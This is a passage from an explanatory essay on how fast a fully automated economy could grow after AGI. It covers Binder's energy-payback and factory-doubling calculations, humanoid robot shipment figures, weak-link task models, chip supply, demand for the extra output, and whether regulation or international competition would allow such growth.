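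That calculation leaves out the factories. Binder added them by asking how long each plant must run before its products embody as much energy as the plant itself. An aluminium smelting cell takes 16 days and a factory for power chips 151. When the economy grows at a rate g per day, the average plant has been running for only 1/g days, so amortisation again makes faster growth more expensive. Summing over 36 processes, he got a payback time of 10.4 + 154g days, and therefore

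g = 1/(10.4 + 154g).

The solution is a growth rate of about 0.054 per day, which means a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in processing materials and building plants raise the doubling time to 16 days. Across four designs, with and without storage and long power lines, it stays between about ten days and a month, even with up to twelve days of transport and waiting at every link in the supply chain.

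The construction times look optimistic. Binder had Claude estimate them, and it gave two to three weeks for most plants. If every plant took 168 days to build, as Tesla's Shanghai factory did, the same equation would give a doubling time of about 32 days for the system with storage and a 1,000 km line. Binder also got 32 days, without lags, when he replaced his lightweight factories with ones as capital-intensive as today's. So either much slower construction or much more capital-intensive factories would still leave the energy limit at around a month.

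The equipment is less certain. Manufacturers do not yet make the two-layer perovskite cells at scale, and Binder's assumed efficiency of 25% is close to the laboratory record of 28%. Researchers have run the battery's catalyst for hundreds of hours, but in this design it must last a year. Building around 100 terawatts of the panels, five to six times the world's present power use, would also exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium. Seawater contains more iodine, and Binder thinks other designs could do without caesium.

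His result removes energy as an obstacle to doubling in weeks, but it doesn't show that the rest of the economy could grow that fast. When he made energy free in the US tables, the growth rate rose only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, which still means doubling every five and a half months. The production of steel, machine tools and other equipment then limited growth. Binder thinks mining and smelting could speed up enough, but that vehicles, robots and chips might be slower because they need long supply chains and precise manufacturing. Posting online as djbinder, however, he has doubted that chips in particular would hold growth back.

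Energy would also limit nanotechnology. Binder thinks machines that store power overnight and send it over long distances would still have a doubling time of weeks, because they need batteries and conductors. If the machines could do everything where the sunlight falls, he could not rule out a doubling time of several days.

### How many doublings there is room for

Shulman noted that humanity uses less than a thousandth of the energy that the Earth could handle as heat. A thousandfold increase would take only ten doublings. Solar power on land may allow slightly fewer. Binder calculates that covering all land with his panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, a little over eight doublings from today's 18.

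So few doublings leave little time for experience curves to shorten the doubling time. Forethought reached a doubling time of hours by counting from fewer than 100,000 robots, which leaves room for 30 doublings. Mines, smelters and power stations already exist in huge numbers, so they have room for fewer. If industry's energy use grows in step with its equipment, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the economy would cover all land with solar panels in just over five years, and its doubling time would by then be three months. The first three doublings would take three of those five years, so the starting speed would matter more than the eventual maximum. Reaching a doubling time of weeks before land ran out would require faster learning or a deliberate redesign of the whole industrial system, as Binder has attempted for solar power.

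## What could delay or prevent the growth

A doubling time of about a year applies to an economy with full automation and an ideal mix of industries. Today's economy has neither, and owners, voters and governments might not want to use most of its output to build more factories.

### Today's robots and AI-directed workers

Estimates of current humanoid production differ by a factor of two. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists counts of 19,100 and about 22,000 shipments worldwide, and an industry alliance's count of over 30,000 from Chinese firms alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000. Some counts exclude robots on wheels, which may explain part of the gap. By the 22,000 count, shipments nearly quadrupled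 in a year.

Humanoid robots do little industrial work so far. Chinese manufacturers are trying them out on factory lines. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, had built about 18,000 two-legged robots by August, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). More than 11,000 of them were the G1, a child-sized model that sells for about $13,500. Its rival AgiBot had made 20,000 robots by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Ordinary industrial robots are far more common, but Forethought found that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

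Morgan Stanley expects Chinese firms to ship 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). If shipments quadrupled every year, they would reach about 13 million in 2030, roughly the scale that Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could produce. Growing that fast is much easier from a small base, and it would require buyers with useful work for the robots.

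Until then, people could do the physical work under AI direction. Forethought multiplies three gains to estimate how much this would raise output:

- a factor of 2 from better individual work, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average;
- a factor of 3 from better management, because top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm;
- a factor of 2 from office workers who move into manual jobs.

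Multiplying the three factors gives 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10 and calls uncertain. The factor of 3 is the most doubtful, since top firms may also have newer machines and better products, which advice alone can't supply. The other two factors together give a fourfold gain, but they ignore the need for equipment. If both count as extra labour and the stock of machines stays the same, the usual formula, in which output scales with labour to the power of two thirds, reduces that gain to 2.5-fold and the total to between seven and eight. Power stations employ few people, so better-directed staff would not produce ten times the electricity. A tenfold gain is more plausible in assembly and construction than across all of industry.

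### How long the first doubling takes

Robots would start as a tiny part of the economy. In Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* (2026), a simple model shows how long they would take to matter. Investors put a share s of today's output Y into an automated sector each year, and the sector reinvests everything it makes and grows at the rate g. Its capital K then follows

dK/dt = gK + sY, so K = (sY/g)(exp(gt) − 1).

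If producing one unit of annual output takes k units of capital, the automated sector matches today's whole economy when K = kY. That happens after

T = ln(1 + gk/s)/g years.

With g = 0.6 and k = 3, the doubling takes 4.5 years if investment is 13% of GDP, roughly what the United States now spends on structures, equipment and housing. It takes 12.5 years if investment is 0.1% of GDP, so cutting investment 130-fold delays the doubling by only eight years. Binder's own results for the two cases are about five and twelve years.

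Binder's fuller model covers 71 industries, which an imaginary planner expands as fast as possible while keeping consumption at its present level. Machinery and metal production double within months because their current output is so small compared with what fast growth requires. Utilities, including electricity, grow slowest because they are already large and need a lot of capital. Binder uses them as the best single measure of the economy's size. The table shows how many years utilities take to grow, assuming no construction lags.

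| Assumptions | Twice today's output | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing at full cost, current hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computing at full cost, emergency hours | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

The first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3 with emergency hours, a half-year lag and half of GDP reinvested. If people reinvest only 30% of GDP and the lag is a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Scrapping houses, shops and offices for parts would save a few months at most, since people still use most of them and they contain little that a factory needs.

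These times begin when AI and robots can already do every job. Real investors would also lack the planner's foresight, and early automated construction would probably be slow. But industry may already be heavily automated by the time AI and robots can do every job, which would shorten the transition. Binder mentions most of these points but does not model them.

New technology often spreads slowly, too. In his talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, noting that more than 20 years had passed since a well-known 2005 driving contest. Binder replies that an AI able to do any job would fit into firms like a newly hired skilled worker, and that a few years of delay matter little when AGI might arrive in 2030 or 2050. This reply is more convincing for office work than for factories, which need sites, permits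 and power connections. Slow adoption would postpone the growth without lowering its eventual rate.

### Tasks that still need people

A more fundamental objection is that machines may never do everything, or may take many decades to do so. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model output as a combination of many tasks:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Yᵢ is the amount of task i done. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0, more of one task can't make up for less of another at all, just as extra wheels can't replace a car's engine. Whenever σ is below 1, the scarcest tasks limit output however abundant the others become. Jones and Tonetti call these tasks weak links and use σ = 0.3.

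Suppose machines do some tasks in unlimited amounts, and those tasks now account for a share c of costs. If nothing else changes, output grows by a factor of

(1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited software would raise output by less than 1%. Cognitive work is a third of GDP, and an unlimited supply of it would raise output by just under 20%.

Jones and Tonetti estimated how quickly weak links disappear by having ChatGPT list typical tasks and judge when machines took them over. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation continues as in the past, growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always need people.

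Projections of how much automation will raise output are still changing. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti projected that output would be 4% above its earlier trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. They lowered the 2060 figure to 13% in March. In May, Jones projected 13% growth in 2040 for the fast case. The results also depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of how fast tasks were automated. Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, but the gap shrinks to 0.1 points if automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated.

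Binder argues that a few tasks that still needed people would not hold growth back for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move into it. Output could then grow 20-fold, or about 4.3 doublings, before labour ran short. He expects AI to have taken over the last tasks by then.

The formula above assumes that workers don't move between tasks. If workers start evenly spread over all tasks and then all move into the last 5%, each of those tasks gets 20 times as many workers. The table shows how much output can grow in each case, with unlimited machines for all other tasks.

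| σ | Nobody moves | Everyone moves into the last 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (no gain) | 20-fold |
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |

Binder therefore gets 20-fold growth by cautiously assuming that tasks cannot substitute for one another, but also by optimistically assuming that workers can move freely between them. An accountant may need years to become an electrician, although AI coaching could shorten the training. The 20-fold figure also requires the work left to people to be a twentieth of what they do today. On Jones and Tonetti's count, people now do only 19% of all tasks, so if 5% of *all* tasks stayed human, moving everyone into them would multiply the workers there by only 3.8.

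Jones and Tonetti's full model also lets workers move, so the slow growth they forecast comes partly from how slowly they expect machines to take over the remaining tasks. The blogger Bayesian Investor argues in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that nearly all of the disagreement stems from different views on when robots will match a typical worker at general labour. The blogger expects this around 2030, with growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, and thinks Jones's slower forecast implies that robots will reach this level in the 2040s or later.

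Growth also depends on which tasks still need humans. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work likely to stay human for decades include caring for a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten class, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. Only the rewiring resembles work needed to build factories. The others could keep GDP growth low while machine production soared. In computing, for example, Jones notes that a phone now holds about 100 million times as many transistors as a device of the early 1970s, yet information technology has stayed between about 3% and 4.5% of the US economy since 1985. Physical capital can therefore grow rapidly while GDP grows slowly, though probably not if capital doubles every year and absorbs most of the economy's output.

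### What economists' forecasts assume

Other forecasts also depend mainly on how much work machines can do. Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is among the lowest. Jones and Tonetti report that he expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel get 0.7 points from a similar method with different data choices. Binder objects that Acemoglu in effect assumed AI would stay at its 2023 abilities for ten years. If so, the estimate has little bearing on an economy in which robots build factories.

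In a survey of growth models last revised in September 2025, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek consider much fuller automation. Jones and Tonetti place them among the economists who show that growth could become explosive if AI automates both production and research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that growth could become explosive without full automation. In their simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years when AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other fields. This result depends on research improving technology, while Binder's yearly doubling does not.

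### Advanced chips

Some of Binder's readers expect chips to be the main obstacle. Chip plants are complicated and slow to build, and the most advanced ones depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns and are especially hard to make in larger numbers. Binder replies that chips are a small part of physical capital and that the industry can make up for long delays by starting more plants.

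If a chip plant takes three years to build and the economy doubles every year, the industry needs eight times its current capacity in three years, so it must have seven plants under construction for every one in operation. Building that many is expensive, but data centres make up only 0.5% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so it could afford to spend several times as much on them. The first three years would be harder, because chip output would depend on plants that firms began before anyone knew how many chips the robots would need.

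The number of chips needed to run the robots could vary enormously. At Binder's rates of 130 workers per eight-chip server and four workers per robot, 20 million robots need about 5 million chips, and the industry already makes millions of such chips a year. If the AI needed 100 times as much computing, the same robots would need 500 million, and a shortage could delay the expansion for years. Binder concedes that very high computing needs could slow growth for a time, and that he hasn't studied chip production in detail.

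### Who would buy the output

Most production today eventually serves consumers, and readers of Binder's work have asked who would buy so much if the economy doubled every year or faster. At first, the buyers would mostly be other factories. Robot makers would order steel and motors, and steel mills would order furnaces and power stations. But owners invest because they expect someone to want the final products, so weak demand for those products could slow the growth.

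Consumers could absorb several doublings of physical output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output, or at least 3.3 doublings, before counting new goods that cheap production would make possible. The estimate reflects what people would want, but they must also be able to pay for it. If automation removed most wages, consumer spending would depend on who owned the machines and how much governments redistributed. Beyond these first doublings, growth would depend more on new kinds of goods, military spending or huge public projects.

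People would also consume some output that could have gone into new factories. In Binder's calculation, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months instead of every ten, and the flow of goods to consumers doubles at the same rate. Mining costs and construction lags lengthen the doubling time to a little over two years. People now consume about four fifths of what the economy produces, so even reinvesting half would require a large change in behaviour. In Binder's transition model, utilities would still double in under six years with a fifth of GDP invested, emergency hours and no lags. Saving more than about 70% would not speed up the first doubling, because the machinery industry couldn't expand any faster.

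Binder expects competition between countries to push reinvestment up. If one country doubled its output every 10 months and an equally large rival did so every 20 months, the first would produce 2.3 times as much as its rival after two years. But a country that felt safe might prefer to consume more and reinvest less.

### Regulation and competition

Governments could restrict the robots, refuse permits for factories and power stations, or tax the investment heavily. The public might demand this to protect jobs or landscapes, or because it distrusts AI. Binder thinks regulation would slow the growth but is very unlikely to stop it. If one American state banned the robots, builders would move to another. If the United States banned them and China did not, China would gain a much larger industrial base. If both countries banned them, they would have to keep every other country from acquiring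 the technology for as long as the ban lasted.

Once output doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much as its rival, including weapons. The early advantage would be smaller. In Binder's transition case with half of GDP reinvested and half-year lags, the leader's utilities reach four times their starting size after 6.6 years. A rival two years behind would by then have slightly more than doubled its own, so the leader would be ahead by a factor of just under two. Governments would have several years to notice the gap and respond by joining the race or negotiating limits.

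Restraint may also be easier to enforce than Binder suggests. Large factories, mines and power stations are hard to hide, and only a few countries make the most advanced chips and the equipment for producing them. Those countries could limit the expansion for a while if they agreed. But their temptation to cheat would grow, and the agreement would weaken as other countries learned to make the equipment.

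A contributor who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". The criticism is fair, because input-output tables can show how fast automated industry could grow, but not when AI will be able to run it or whether governments will allow it. Binder argues that someone would go ahead, based on how he expects states and investors to behave, but he doesn't estimate how likely this is.
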